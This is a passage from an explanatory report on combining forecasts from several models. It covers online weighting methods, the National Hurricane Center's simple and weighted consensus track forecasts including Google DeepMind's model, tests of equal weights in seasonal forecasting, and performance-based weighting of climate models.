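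This flexibility raises the limit on regret, which grows in proportion to √(ST ln(mT/S)) for S periods with a different best model in each. With ten models and 1,000 rounds, going from one period to four nearly doubles the limit. A positive α also keeps giving weight to worse models if conditions never change. Choosing α therefore involves much the same trade-off as choosing the length of a rolling window.

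### Online weights for US growth

Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li (2026), in *From Many Models, One*, first released in December 2025, found large gains from weights that update after every forecast. They forecast US output growth one quarter ahead for the 48 quarters from 2008 to 2019. They used echo state networks, which are neural networks whose internal connections are set at random, so that the analyst fits only the final step to data. They built 16 pools of 1,000 networks, one for each pairing of four designs with four ways of varying the networks.

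They compared four methods: the simple average, inverse-MSE weights from the last four quarters, follow the leader, and AdaHedge, which uses exponential weights and sets its own learning rate from past losses. The table gives MSEs for three pools, relative to the MSE of a forecast of average past growth. In the second and third pools, the networks also differed in how strongly fitting pulled their estimated constants towards zero.

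| Method | Design B, same settings | Design B, varied settings | Design A, varied fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.730 | 0.832 | 0.741 |
| Last four quarters | 0.727 | 0.802 | 0.713 |
| Follow the leader | 0.587 | 0.465 | 0.907 |
| AdaHedge | 0.590 | 0.484 | 0.588 |

AdaHedge beat the simple average in all 16 pools, with an MSE 19 to 42 percent lower. Follow the leader beat it in 14 but did much worse in the other two, one of which is in the last column. The four-quarter weights improved on the simple average by less than 5 percent in every pool.

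These gains are far larger than those in most economic studies, partly because the simple average was a weak benchmark. In the pools with varied fitting, about a fifth of the networks were pulled so strongly towards zero that their forecasts barely changed. For design B with varied settings, the simple average was less accurate than an ordinary autoregression, whose relative MSE was 0.758.

Ballarin and colleagues also redrew each pool 100 times and picked one network from each draw using only pre-2008 data. On average, the chosen network beat the simple average for all 16 kinds of pool. AdaHedge's MSE was 2 to 30 percent lower than the chosen network's, a smaller gain than it had over the simple average. All the pools forecast the same 48 quarters, including one deep recession, so their results are not independent.

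Their simulations show when online weights are likely to help. In one setting, each model used 5 of 30 relevant predictors. The table gives MSEs relative to the best individual model in hindsight, with and without the correct model in the pool.

| Method | Correct model included | Correct model excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 1.48 | 0.97 |
| Rolling inverse-MSE weights | 1.44 | 0.96 |
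| Follow the leader | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| AdaHedge | 1.01 | 0.99 |

When one model was clearly best, the online methods found it and performed nearly as well, but averaging the models was slightly better when each had a different part of the information.

### A new model with a short record

A new model can be much better than the existing ones, as Google DeepMind's was for hurricane tracks. Suppose the pool has ten models, each with an MSE of 1, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.8, so the average of the ten forecasts has an MSE of 0.82. The next table shows three possible new models. "Half the weight" means that the new model gets half and the ten old models share the other half equally. The last column gives the chance that the new model has a lower MSE than the old average over the new model's first ten forecasts.

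| Newcomer | Newcomer's MSE | MSE with equal weights | MSE with half the weight on newcomer | Chance of better record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 83% |
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 26% |
| Poor | 2.00 | 0.83 | 1.11 | 5% |

(The covariance between the newcomer's errors and each old model's is 0.4 in the first row and 0.8 in the others.)

Equal weighting protects the forecaster from a poor new model but wastes most of the benefit of a much better one for as long as the ten old models stay in the pool. Inverse-MSE weights don't solve this. Even weights based on the true MSEs would give the much better model only 17 percent of the weight, for an MSE of 0.69. It is more effective to treat the average of the old models as one forecast and the new model as another.

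A trial period helps the forecaster decide when to do that. Suppose the three kinds of newcomer are equally likely. At the start, equal weighting has an expected MSE of 0.80, compared with 0.83 for giving the newcomer half the weight. If the newcomer then beats the old average over ten forecasts, the chance that it is much better rises from 33 to 73 percent. Giving it half the weight now has an expected MSE of 0.63, compared with 0.77 for equal weighting. The forecaster can make this change before the difference is statistically significant, which would take about 90 forecasts to detect with 80 percent power.

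The conclusion depends on how common much better models are. If only 5 percent of new models are much better, 75 percent are ordinary and 20 percent are poor, most of those that pass the trial will be ordinary models that got lucky. A model that passes then has only a 17 percent chance of being much better, and giving it half the weight is no better than equal weighting. A forecaster should therefore use a longer trial if new models arrive often and few have improved on the old ones. Strong independent reasons to expect an improvement, such as an important new source of data, justify a shorter one.

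With exponential weights, the forecaster also has to decide how to count the rounds before a model arrived. Mourtada and Maillard treat the missing model as if it had made the combined forecast in those rounds, so it starts with neither a lead nor a deficit. Counting the rounds as zero loss would give it an unfair lead. Its starting weight reflects how promising it seems. They measure regret against each model only from its arrival. For squared error with forecasts and outcomes between 0 and 1, their limit on regret against a single model that arrives in round 100 is about 13 in total by round 1,000, or 0.015 per forecast.

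Pools of human forecasters change even more often. *Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts* (Capistrán and Timmermann, 2008) studies surveys whose participants join, leave and return. Estimating weights by regression requires a common record of forecasts, so the forecaster has to discard participants with too few. In simulations, this made regression perform worse relative to the simple average. One alternative in the paper gives inverse-MSE weights to participants with a long enough record and equal weights to the others.

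On 14 economic series, most methods lost to the simple average. But for about half of the series, a regression that corrected the average itself did better:

corrected forecast = a + b × simple average

This requires estimating only two constants, however many forecasters there are, and new forecasters can join the average at once. McAlinn (2020) develops Bayesian rules for the same problem in *Bayesian updating rules for entry and exit of forecast* and describes the problem as almost absent from the literature.

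A forecaster can lengthen a computer model's record by running the model on past dates. Capistrán and Timmermann warn that forecasts made after the event can benefit from knowledge nobody had at the time, for example through the choice of model or later revisions to the data. The test is fair only if the past dates are out of sample and the model receives the data as they stood at the time.

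## How do simple and weighted averages perform in hurricane and seasonal forecasting?

For hurricane tracks, a simple average of several models is usually more accurate than any one of them, and a good weighted average does about as well or slightly better. But in the Atlantic in 2025, the three-day track forecasts from Google DeepMind's new model had errors 33 percent lower than the simple average's and 24 percent lower than the weighted average's. Seasonal forecasters have much shorter records, which seldom show that unequal weights are better than equal ones.

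### How the National Hurricane Center combines models

The US National Hurricane Center issues a forecast every six hours for each tropical storm or hurricane in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific. Each forecast gives the position of the storm's centre and the strength of its winds up to 120 hours (five days) ahead. The track error is the distance in nautical miles (1.85 kilometres each) between the forecast position and the storm's true position, as the Center reconstructs it afterwards.

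The Center's forecasters consult many models, including the American Global Forecast System (GFS), the European Centre's global model and several finer-scale models built for hurricanes. The large models run too slowly to be ready in time for the Center's forecast. For example, the GFS run that starts from noon data finishes at about 4 p.m., an hour after the Center releases its forecast. The Center therefore shifts the previous run's track to pass through the storm's observed position at noon.

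The Center also combines the models automatically, and calls each combination a consensus. Its simple consensus for Atlantic tracks, TVCA, gives equal weight to every available member and requires at least two. *Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025) lists nine possible members for 2025: the GFS, the British model, the European model, the average of the European Centre's repeated runs, and five hurricane models. Members are sometimes missing at longer ranges, so the five-day position may come from a different set of models than the 12-hour one.

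Averaging forecasts of a storm's position works much like averaging temperatures, except that errors can cancel in two directions. If one model puts the storm 60 miles too far north and another puts it 80 miles too far east, their average is 30 miles too far north and 40 miles too far east, which is a 50-mile error, smaller than either model's. Because distance is a convex loss, the error of the averaged forecast can never exceed the mean of the individual models' errors.

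The weighted consensus is the HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach (HCCA), named after the Hurricane Forecast Improvement Program. It weights its members by their past performance and tries to correct their biases. If a model's three-day forecasts have tended to place storms 20 miles too far east, a full correction would move its next three-day forecast 20 miles west. HCCA also has different members from TVCA. In 2024, for example, it included the average of the GFS's repeated runs and left out two of the hurricane models. A difference in accuracy between HCCA and TVCA can come from the weights, the bias corrections or the choice of models.

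### The 2025 Atlantic season

The table shows average track errors from *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). Within each column, all the forecasts cover the same occasions.

| Forecast | 24 hours | 72 hours | 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| TVCA (simple average) | 36.2 | 98.8 | 189.7 |
| HCCA (weighted and corrected) | 31.3 | 87.4 | 162.4 |
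| Google DeepMind | 26.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 |
| European model | 37.8 | 102.7 | 174.5 |
| GFS, average of repeated runs | 40.1 | 100.4 | 192.3 |
| Canadian model | 48.6 | 126.1 | 179.9 |
| HAFS-A, a US hurricane model | 45.1 | 107.1 | 180.2 |
| GFS, single run | 46.0 | 128.6 | 362.3 |
| Official forecast | 31.1 | 81.4 | 168.5 |
| Number of forecasts | 170 | 103 | 59 |

At 72 hours, TVCA was slightly more accurate than the best conventional guidance from a single model, the average of the GFS's repeated runs. At 120 hours, it was less accurate than four single models: DeepMind's, the European, the Canadian and HAFS-A.

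Some very poor members made TVCA's five-day forecasts worse. The GFS had an average error of 362 miles, and two of the hurricane models had errors of 311 and 247 miles. Much of the GFS's error came from Hurricane Melissa, which it forecast to turn away too early, before reaching Jamaica. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that the storm raised the GFS's four-to-seven-day errors by roughly 20 to 30 percent.

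The GFS also influences TVCA indirectly, because three of the hurricane models take starting or boundary data from it. Those three and the GFS made up four of the nine members. Averaging still reduced the error at 120 hours, when TVCA missed by 190 miles and the six members with published errors missed by an average of 246.

HCCA's errors were 11 to 15 percent lower than TVCA's at every range from 12 to 120 hours. That is a large gain for a weighted combination, but it comes from few storms. The comparison covers at most 11 named storms, since it leaves out the season's first two, which came before DeepMind's forecasts were available. Many storms also don't last long enough for five-day forecasts.

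Successive forecasts for the same storm aren't independent either. If successive differences between two models' errors have a correlation of 0.7, as in the earlier hurricane example, the 103 forecasts at 72 hours are equivalent to about 18 independent ones, and the 59 at 120 hours to about 10. HCCA's 11-mile lead over DeepMind's model at 120 hours is therefore very weak evidence that HCCA is more accurate. If the differences had a standard deviation of 100 miles, the standard error of their average would be about 31 miles.

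### Does the weighted consensus keep its lead?

HCCA's advantage was much smaller in 2024. Its errors were within about 5 percent of TVCA's at every range, and both did better than every individual model. At 72 hours, across 150 forecasts, TVCA had an average error of 68.4 miles, HCCA 68.7 and the best individual model 76.3. As is typical for a pool of comparable models, averaging gave a worthwhile gain and weighting added little more.

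Cangialosi and colleagues rank TVCA and HCCA among the best models over the 2023 to 2025 seasons, with TVCA slightly better at longer ranges. HCCA had lower five-day errors than TVCA in both 2024 and 2025, so it probably did considerably worse in 2023. The 2025 season alone would have made weighting look clearly helpful at five days.

The accuracy of the individual models shows why long-range weights are hard to set. The table gives their average errors at 120 hours, with ranks in brackets.

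| Model | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GFS, single run | 157.5 (1) | 362.3 (7) |
| European model | 164.1 (2) | 174.5 (1) |
| HWRF | 165.1 (3) | 311.1 (6) |
| HMON | 172.3 (4) | 247.0 (5) |
| HAFS-A | 177.4 (5=) | 180.2 (3) |
| Canadian model | 177.4 (5=) | 179.9 (2) |
| HAFS-B | 201.7 (7) | 203.6 (4) |

(HWRF, HMON and the two versions of HAFS are US hurricane models.)

The GFS went from first in 2024 to last a year later, and the correlation between the two seasons' ranks is −0.34. With so few storms, much of this change could be chance. Still, a forecaster who set five-day weights from the 2024 season alone would have favoured the model that did worst the next season.

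Biases can change just as quickly. The Center's official five-day positions were on average 62 miles too far to the south-southwest in 2024 and 120 miles too far to the east-northeast in 2025. Correcting the 2025 forecasts for the previous year's bias would have moved them further in the wrong direction, increasing the average displacement to about 169 miles. The average bias over the five years to 2024 was only 11 miles, so a correction based on that period would have made little difference.

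Weights made less difference to forecasts of wind strength. In the Atlantic in 2025, the intensity errors of HCCA and the Center's simple consensus were within about 4 percent of each other at every forecast range.

### A model that no longer fits the pool

DeepMind's model learned from past weather and hurricane tracks instead of solving the equations of the atmosphere. It starts from the European Centre's estimate of current conditions. The Center uses the average of 50 of the model's runs.

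In the eastern Pacific in 2025, DeepMind's model was slightly worse than HCCA and the simple consensus at 12 and 24 hours, but it then took a lead that grew with forecast length. At 120 hours, its average error was 87 miles over 49 forecasts, compared with 121 miles for HCCA and 128 for the simple consensus.

Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), which announced the model's public release, says that the model can give an extra day of warning. The 2025 Atlantic figures support this relative to the best conventional model, the European one. DeepMind's average error at 72 hours (66.5 miles) was close to the European model's at 48 hours (65.2 miles). The gain over HCCA was about 12 hours, since HCCA's error was 66.3 miles at 60 hours. At 120 hours, DeepMind's model was only about as accurate as the European one.

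The earlier record covered only one season in two oceans, but DeepMind's model kept its lead in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports results through 6 September that James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, compiled for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific combined. DeepMind's model had the lowest track errors of all the publicly available guidance, and its five-day error was as much as 30 percent lower than the official forecast's. HCCA was the most accurate for intensity. Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) reports that DeepMind's model was still ahead of the official track forecasts in mid-October.

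Averaging conventional models could not have helped much with Hurricane Isaias, which struck Florida in October 2026, because the American and European physics-based ensembles both put its landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late. DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall three days in advance to within a few hours, and came closest to the actual location.

These 2026 results still come mostly from Pacific storms. The Atlantic had ten named storms and one hurricane, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), while the eastern Pacific had 20 named storms and ten hurricanes, according to Commander's *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (2026). Most of the Atlantic storms were also brief, so they gave few chances to test a five-day forecast. The Center published its full evaluation of each of the previous two seasons the following spring, and its 2026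 evaluation should show how the models did in each ocean separately.

### What happens to the case for averaging?

At most ranges, DeepMind's model was no longer comparable in accuracy with the rest of the pool. Under the condition derived earlier, the average of two unbiased forecasts beats the better one when their error correlation is below

(3 − r²)/(2r)

where r is the worse one's error divided by the better one's. The next table applies this to some of the Center's guidance, treating average distances as if they were root mean squared errors.

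| Season and range | Better forecast | Worse forecast | Averaging helps if correlation is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic 2024, 72 hours | European model, 76.3 | GFS, 82.1 | 0.86 |
| Atlantic 2025, 72 hours | DeepMind, 66.5 | HCCA, 87.4 | 0.48 |
| Atlantic 2025, 72 hours | DeepMind, 66.5 | European model, 102.7 | 0.20 |
| Atlantic 2025, 120 hours | HCCA, 162.4 | DeepMind, 173.1 | 0.87 |
| Pacific 2025, 120 hours | DeepMind, 87.3 | HCCA, 121.3 | 0.38 |

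In 2024, the European model and the GFS were so close in accuracy that averaging them would have helped unless their errors were very highly correlated. In 2025, an equal average of the European model and DeepMind's would have improved on DeepMind's three-day forecasts only if the two models' errors were almost unrelated, which is unlikely because both start from the European Centre's estimate of current conditions. At five days in the Atlantic, DeepMind's model and HCCA were similarly accurate, and their average would probably have beaten both. The same two forecasts can therefore be similarly accurate at one range but not at another, even within a season.

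The Center has responded by changing the pool and keeping equal weights. The National Hurricane Center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models* (2026) gives six members for the simple track consensus:

- DeepMind's model
- the average of the GFS's repeated runs
- the European model
- the British model
- HAFS-A
- the US Navy's hurricane model

The new list drops the single GFS run and three US hurricane models, including the two with the largest five-day errors among those models in 2025. DeepMind's model now gets one-sixth of the weight.

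With a one-sixth weight on DeepMind's model, the average gains only part of the benefit of that model's accuracy. If the other five members each had a three-day error of 105 miles, and their errors had correlations of 0.7 with one another and 0.5 with those of DeepMind's model, the average of the five would have an error of about 92 miles. Adding DeepMind's model with equal weight would lower the error to 83 miles, but DeepMind's model alone would have an error of 66.5 miles.

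Both the simple consensus and HCCA, which can give a better model more weight, now include DeepMind's model. An earlier version of the National Hurricane Center's list had the model in the simple consensus but not in HCCA, so it may have been added to HCCA later. From 2026 on, comparing DeepMind's model with either consensus partly means comparing the model with itself.

Besides accuracy, the Center wants consistency from one forecast to the next, because officials cannot easily decide whom to evacuate if the predicted landfall jumps back and forth every six hours. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had much lower track errors than the official forecast, but its early forecasts shifted erratically. Franklin judged that the official forecast had settled on the correct track sooner. From 2023 to 2025, the official Atlantic forecasts were about as accurate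 as TVCA at four and five days, but changed less from one forecast to the next.

### Krishnamurti's superensemble

The idea behind HCCA goes back to the meteorologist T. N. Krishnamurti of Florida State University. In 1999, Krishnamurti and colleagues published *Improved Weather and Seasonal Climate Forecasts from Multimodel Superensemble*, which used regression to combine models:

forecast = observed average + a₁(f₁ − f̄₁) + … + aₘ(fₘ − f̄ₘ)

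Here f̄₁ is the first model's average forecast over the training period, and a₁ to aₘ are the regression weights. Subtracting each model's average removes its bias. Suppose the normal temperature is 15 degrees. One model forecasts 17 on average and now forecasts 19, while another forecasts 14 on average and now forecasts 15. With weights of 0.5 and 0.3, the combined forecast is 15 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 16.3 degrees.

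The superensemble estimates separate weights for each location on a weather map, so a model can get a large weight over India and a small or negative one over Canada. Krishnamurti and colleagues reported that the superensemble beat the individual models and the simple average in forecasts of weather, seasonal climate and hurricanes.

Viatcheslav Kharin and Francis Zwiers tested the same idea in *Climate Predictions with Multimodel Ensembles* (2002), using ten models' simulations of atmospheric pressure patterns, and got a less favourable result. The simple average was best in the tropics. Outside the tropics, the best method was a regression that corrected the simple average as a whole, like the one Capistrán and Timmermann tested. The superensemble did worse than both, and Kharin and Zwiers concluded that the sample was too small to estimate so many weights reliably.

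The Center's guidance still includes the university's hurricane version. In the Atlantic in 2025, its average error was 3 percent lower than that of TVCA, the simple average, at 72 hours but 21 percent higher at 120 hours. At 120 hours it missed by an average of 229 miles, compared with 162 for HCCA, although both methods use weights and bias corrections. Their errors differed more from each other than from the simple average's, so a good result for HCCA is weak evidence about weighting in general.

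### Testing equal weights in seasonal forecasts

A seasonal forecast predicts whether the coming months will be warmer or wetter than normal. It cannot predict the weather on a particular day, but slow changes such as El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific, shift the odds for a whole season. Each year has only one winter, so even 40 years of records contain only 40 winter outcomes. Modelling centres produce most of the forecasts in these records by running today's models from past conditions.

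In *Is unequal weighting significantly better than equal weighting for multi-model forecasting?* (2013), Timothy DelSole, Xiaosong Yang and Michael Tippett tested equal weighting for seasonal forecasts. With five models, they could not reject equal weights over about 75 percent of the globe for temperature, or about 90 percent of land for precipitation.

Fitted weights never do worse than equal weights on the data used to fit them, so their lower error is evidence against equal weights only if the reduction is larger than chance would explain. With 46 years of data and five models whose weights add up to one, fitted weights would reduce the past MSE by about 9 percent on average even if equal weights were exactly right. A standard test at the 5 percent level would reject equal weights only if the reduction reached about 20 percent.

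Such a test misses many real differences. The table shows how often it would reject equal weights for true disadvantages of different sizes, again assuming five models, 46 years and independent, normally distributed errors.

| MSE of equal weights above the optimum | Chance of rejecting equal weights |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 7.5% | 25% |
| 10% | 33% |

DelSole and colleagues rejected equal weights for temperature over about 25 percent of the globe. A test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would reject them over only about 5 percent if they were optimal everywhere, which suggests that they were not. For precipitation, the test rejected equal weights over 10 percent of land. That result is harder to interpret because neighbouring places have similar weather, so false alarms come in clusters.

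The failure to reject equal weights at the other 75 percent of locations doesn't show that they were optimal there, either. As the table indicates, one would expect a 25 percent rejection rate if equal weights had an MSE 7.5 percent above the optimum at every location. One would also expect that rate if they were nearly optimal in most places and much worse in a few.

A forecaster might still do best with equal weights in either case. Under the break-even rule, estimating four free weights from 46 years of data causes a loss of about 9 percent, which would outweigh a 7.5 percent advantage. Estimated weights could do better where equal weights are much worse than the optimum, as they may be in some of the regions where the test rejected them.

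## How should climate models be weighted when their projections cannot yet be checked?

For temperature, there is fairly good evidence that climate scientists should give less weight to models that exaggerate recent warming. For rainfall and many other regional changes, nobody has found weights that reliably beat equal ones. All of this evidence is indirect, because the outcomes are decades away.

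A climate projection estimates how the climate would respond to a given path of greenhouse gas emissions. It is often given as a 20-year average, such as the average temperature for 2081–2100, because single years vary so much. Temperature records since 1850 contain only eight separate 20-year periods, far too few to estimate weights for thirty models by regression. Seasonal forecasters can test their weights on decades of past seasons.

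Scientists can check a model's simulation of the past against observations, but *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models*, a 2010 paper, warns that they may use the same data to develop, evaluate and weight the models. Weigel points out in *Multimodels on seasonal and multidecadal time-scales* that a good fit today may not last, because approximations that work now may fail in a warmer climate and processes with little effect now, such as carbon-cycle feedbacks, may become important. Several studies that Weigel cites found only a weak relation between how well models simulate the present climate and what they project. Where the relation is weak, knowing which models fit best does little to narrow the range of projections.

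### What right and wrong weights do

Weigel, Knutti and colleagues (2010), in *Risks of model weighting in multi-model climate projections*, studied the problem with a toy model, a few equations that stand in for the climate and the models. Weigel describes the components of a similar toy model for seasonal forecasts:

outcome = predictable signal + natural variability

projection = predictable signal + model error + simulated variability

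Natural variability, also called internal variability, includes runs of warm or cool years that would occur without any change in emissions. Each model simulates such runs too, but at different times from the real ones.

To study climate projections, Weigel and colleagues combined two models using equal, optimal, random and worst possible weights. Optimal weights reduced the mean squared error, but wrong weights could increase it by more, especially when internal variability was high.

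To see why, suppose the first model's own error has a variance of 1, the second's has a variance of 2, the errors are independent, and each model is run once. The table gives the change in MSE compared with equal weights. The random weight on the first model is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the worst weights rely entirely on the second model.

| Variance of simulated variability | Optimal weights | Random weights | Worst weights |
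|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.08 | +0.25 | +1.25 |
| 1 | −0.05 | +0.42 | +1.75 |
| 3 | −0.03 | +0.75 | +2.75 |

Variability adds the same amount to both models' error variances, which makes the models more similar in accuracy and leaves less to gain from weighting. It also increases the accuracy lost by relying on one model instead of averaging the two, because averaging cancels some of the variability. Running each model many times reduces this problem.

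A less extreme mistake is to give the optimal weights to the wrong models, as in the earlier example where A and B swap roles. Once the chance of this mistake reaches 25 percent, optimal weights are no longer expected to do better than equal ones. Moving only halfway from equal to optimal weights raises that threshold to 37.5 percent.

Weigel and colleagues concluded that equal weighting may well be the better and more transparent choice for many applications, though they did not rule out performance weights in principle. One of them, Reto Knutti, was later lead author of *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence* (Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues, 2017), which favours weighting. It argues that irrelevant weights do little harm when there are many models. If all sets of weights are equally likely and every model has an independent error variance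 of 1, random weights raise the MSE by 0.17 with two models but by only 0.03 with thirty. The argument doesn't hold if a few models get most of the weight.

### Why equal votes are not neutral

Climate scientists call equal weighting "model democracy", or one model, one vote. Knutti and colleagues write that this approach assumes that the models are reasonably independent, equally plausible and distributed around reality, and that their range represents the uncertainty. They argue that, strictly speaking, none of these assumptions holds.

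Most of the models come from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which modelling centres around the world run the same experiments. The pool depends largely on which centres exist and what they can afford, and nobody designed it to represent all plausible models. If every model is weighted equally, a centre that submits several versions of its model is counted several times.

Modelling centres also share code. Weigel describes an analysis that grouped models by how similar their simulated climates were. Models from the same institution, or with versions of the same atmospheric component, mostly fell into the same group. Agreement between such models may reflect shared code, so it is weaker evidence than agreement between independent models.

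How much it matters that models share components depends on the question. *Future Global Climate*, a chapter by Lee, Marotzke and colleagues in the 2021 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), describes a test on an earlier generation of models, CMIP5. Treating models with the same atmosphere or ocean component as one model changed the average and range of projected global warming by much less than 0.1 degrees, but it substantially changed how much the models seemed to agree about El Niño.

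The case for weighting by performance is clearest when a model gets something essential wrong. Some models simulate almost no Arctic sea ice in September today, while others simulate more in 2100 than satellites observe now. Neither kind can be used directly to project when the ice will disappear.

### Weighting by performance and independence

Knutti and colleagues give model i a weight proportional to

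exp(−Dᵢ²/σ_D²) / [1 + sum over all other models j of exp(−Sᵢⱼ²/σ_S²)]

and then scale the weights so that they add up to one. The terms are:

- Dᵢ is the distance between model i's simulation and the observations. The numerator is largest for models that fit well.
- Sᵢⱼ is the distance between models i and j. The denominator is about 1 for a model unlike any other and 2 for a model with one exact copy, so each copy gets half the weight.
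- σ_D sets how strongly performance matters. A very large value makes the performance part equal for every model, while a small one gives most of the weight to a few models.
- σ_S sets how close two models must be to count as similar.

The choice of σ_D has a large effect on the weights. If two equally independent models have distances of 0.6 and 0.8 from the observations, the closer one gets nearly eight times the other's weight when σ_D is 0.37, but only 2.4 times when σ_D is 0.57.

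The independence term can wrongly penalise two models that were developed separately but resemble each other because both are accurate. Knutti and colleagues consider this a small problem in their application, where models were much further from the observations than duplicates were from each other.

Weighting also requires choosing which observations to use. Knutti and colleagues recommend choosing them separately for each quantity, so a model could get a large weight for sea ice and a small one for rainfall.

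### The Arctic sea ice test

They tried the formula on September sea ice, using four measures of fit: average ice extent from 1980 to 2013, its trend, average temperatures in each month, and how much those temperatures varied from year to year. They chose these measures because the amount of ice depends on temperature, and ice loss causes further warming as open water absorbs more sunlight.

With moderate emissions, the unweighted models' range for 2100 was too wide to be conclusive. The weighted models projected a nearly ice-free September, with a very likely range of zero to about 4 million square kilometres of ice.

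Because the projections cannot yet be checked, Knutti and colleagues treated each model in turn as if it were reality. They weighted the other models by how well they matched that model's simulated past, then compared the weighted projection with its simulated future. The two were highly correlated.

The test also helped them set σ_D. A range from the 5th to the 95th percentile should contain the stand-in's outcome about 90 percent of the time. The smallest σ_D that achieved this was 0.37, because lower values made the ranges too narrow. But the pool included repeated runs and close relatives of the same models, which made the stand-ins easier to predict. With only one model per institution, the test gave 0.57, which would make the projected ranges about 20 percent wider. Knutti and colleagues used 0.37 because they thought the higher value might be too cautious.

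This kind of test cannot detect an error that all the models share, because the stand-in has it too. Natural variability can also distort the choice of models. Lee and colleagues report that a later study found this problem in the IPCC's selection of models for the sea ice projections in its previous assessment. A model can match three decades of ice loss because it responds correctly to emissions, or because its natural variability happened to match the real climate's. Knutti and colleagues used several measures partly to guard against such chance matches.

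### How the IPCC treated models that warm too fast

The problem became more prominent with the next generation of models, CMIP6. Several of them have a high climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The IPCC's central estimate is 3 degrees, with a very likely range of 2 to 5 degrees. Lee and colleagues describe how its 2021 assessment estimated global warming:

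1. It took three studies that used observed warming to constrain the CMIP6 projections.
2. It averaged their low, central and high estimates separately, giving each study equal weight.
3. It calculated a second set of estimates with a much simpler climate model, based on the assessed climate sensitivity.
4. It averaged the two sets, again with equal weight.

Observations thus reduced the influence of the fastest-warming models, but the IPCC combined the results with simple averages. For the highest emissions scenario, its very likely range for 2081–2100 was 2.4 to 4.8 degrees above the 1995–2014 average, narrower than the range from the unconstrained models. Lee and colleagues consider warming above the assessed range very unlikely but do not exclude it.

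They had no robust way to constrain many other quantities, including average rainfall over land and atmospheric circulation. For these, they by default took the range containing the middle 90 percent of the unweighted models and called it only "likely", meaning a probability of at least 66 percent. The lower probability allows for errors that the spread of the models doesn't show.

The IPCC also kept the fast-warming models in its maps of the climate at 1.5, 2 and 4 degrees of warming, as RealClimate (2021) explains. A model that reaches 2 degrees too early can still provide useful information about a world 2 degrees warmer.

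### Do weights pass harder tests?

O'Reilly, Brunner and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing observational constraints on future European climate in an out-of-sample framework*, made the stand-in test harder. They gave five research groups only the data up to 2014 from 125 CMIP6 simulations, without telling them which simulation was which. The groups used these data to constrain older models' projections for northern Europe, central Europe and the Mediterranean. O'Reilly and colleagues then compared the constrained projections with the simulated climate of 2041–2060.

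Most methods improved the summer temperature projections, with smaller gains for winter. None consistently improved rainfall projections, and several made winter rainfall projections worse. An equal mixture of the five methods had the best average rank for both summer and winter temperature. Some of the methods rescaled the projected changes instead of weighting the models, so the results don't show the effect of weighting alone.

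The test was demanding because 87 of the 125 stand-ins had a climate sensitivity above the older models' range. But the methods also had more to correct for those stand-ins, and the gains were larger. When the groups applied the same methods to real observations, the projections changed only modestly.

Weights that improve temperature projections may not improve projections of other quantities. McDonnell, Bauer and Proistosescu found in *To What Extent Does Discounting 'Hot' Climate Models Improve the Predictive Skill* that discounting fast-warming models reduced errors in temperature projections across much of the world, but they warn that weighting by temperature alone can produce unreliable climate projections.

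Tests against stand-ins for real observations may overstate the benefit of weighting models by performance. Verjans, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *Large potential of performance-based model weighting to improve decadal climate forecast skill*, used such weights to predict sea-surface temperatures on decadal time scales. The gains were large when tested against more than 300 stand-ins, but much smaller, though still significant, against 95 years of real observations. The researchers attribute the difference to limited predictability, the similarity of the weighted and unweighted forecasts, and chance in a single historical record.

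A narrower range of projections also does not show that weighting has worked. Grusdt, Perrette and Robinson (2026), in *On combining climate models into weighted ensembles*, considered methods that average the models under many sets of weights. Averages vary less than individual models, so the range shrinks even before the method uses observations. In their example with 38 models, the unweighted range was 1.26 to 1.56 times as wide as the range of the averages for this reason alone. They recommend reporting the range before and after using the observations.

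Grusdt and colleagues consider it widely accepted that climate models must be weighted by performance and independence to produce reliable projections. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026) also reports growing evidence against weighting models equally, but describes equal weighting as still the prevailing approach. It finds no consensus on the broader question of how to use present-day observations to constrain projections.

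### Choosing a policy without weights

Some researchers would avoid weighting altogether. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) argues that policymakers should treat every credible model as possibly correct, because historical data cannot identify the best one. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) discusses one way to do this, minimax regret. A policy's regret under a given model is its extra cost compared with the best policy for that model. The policymaker chooses the policy whose largest regret across the models is smallest.

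Suppose weak, moderate and strong emissions cuts would have total costs, including climate damage, of 1, 2 and 4 if a slow-warming model is right, and 9, 5 and 4 if a fast-warming one is. A policy's regret is its extra cost over the best policy under the same model. The largest regrets are 5, 1 and 3, so a policymaker who minimizes the largest regret chooses moderate cuts. If a third, even faster-warming model gave costs of 20, 12 and 6, the largest regrets would be 14, 6 and 3, and the policymaker would choose strong cuts instead. This method needs no weights, but adding one extreme model can change the policy, so the choice depends heavily on which models count as credible.

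### What evidence could settle the question?

The most convincing test would be to set weights using old data and check the weighted projections against later observations, for example by using data up to 1990 to project the climate of 2020. Knutti and colleagues explain that this is rarely possible because the early records are short or poor, 30 years may be too short for the effect of emissions to stand out from natural variability, and modellers have already used the later observations to develop their models. There is also only one real climate, so even a clear success could be luck.

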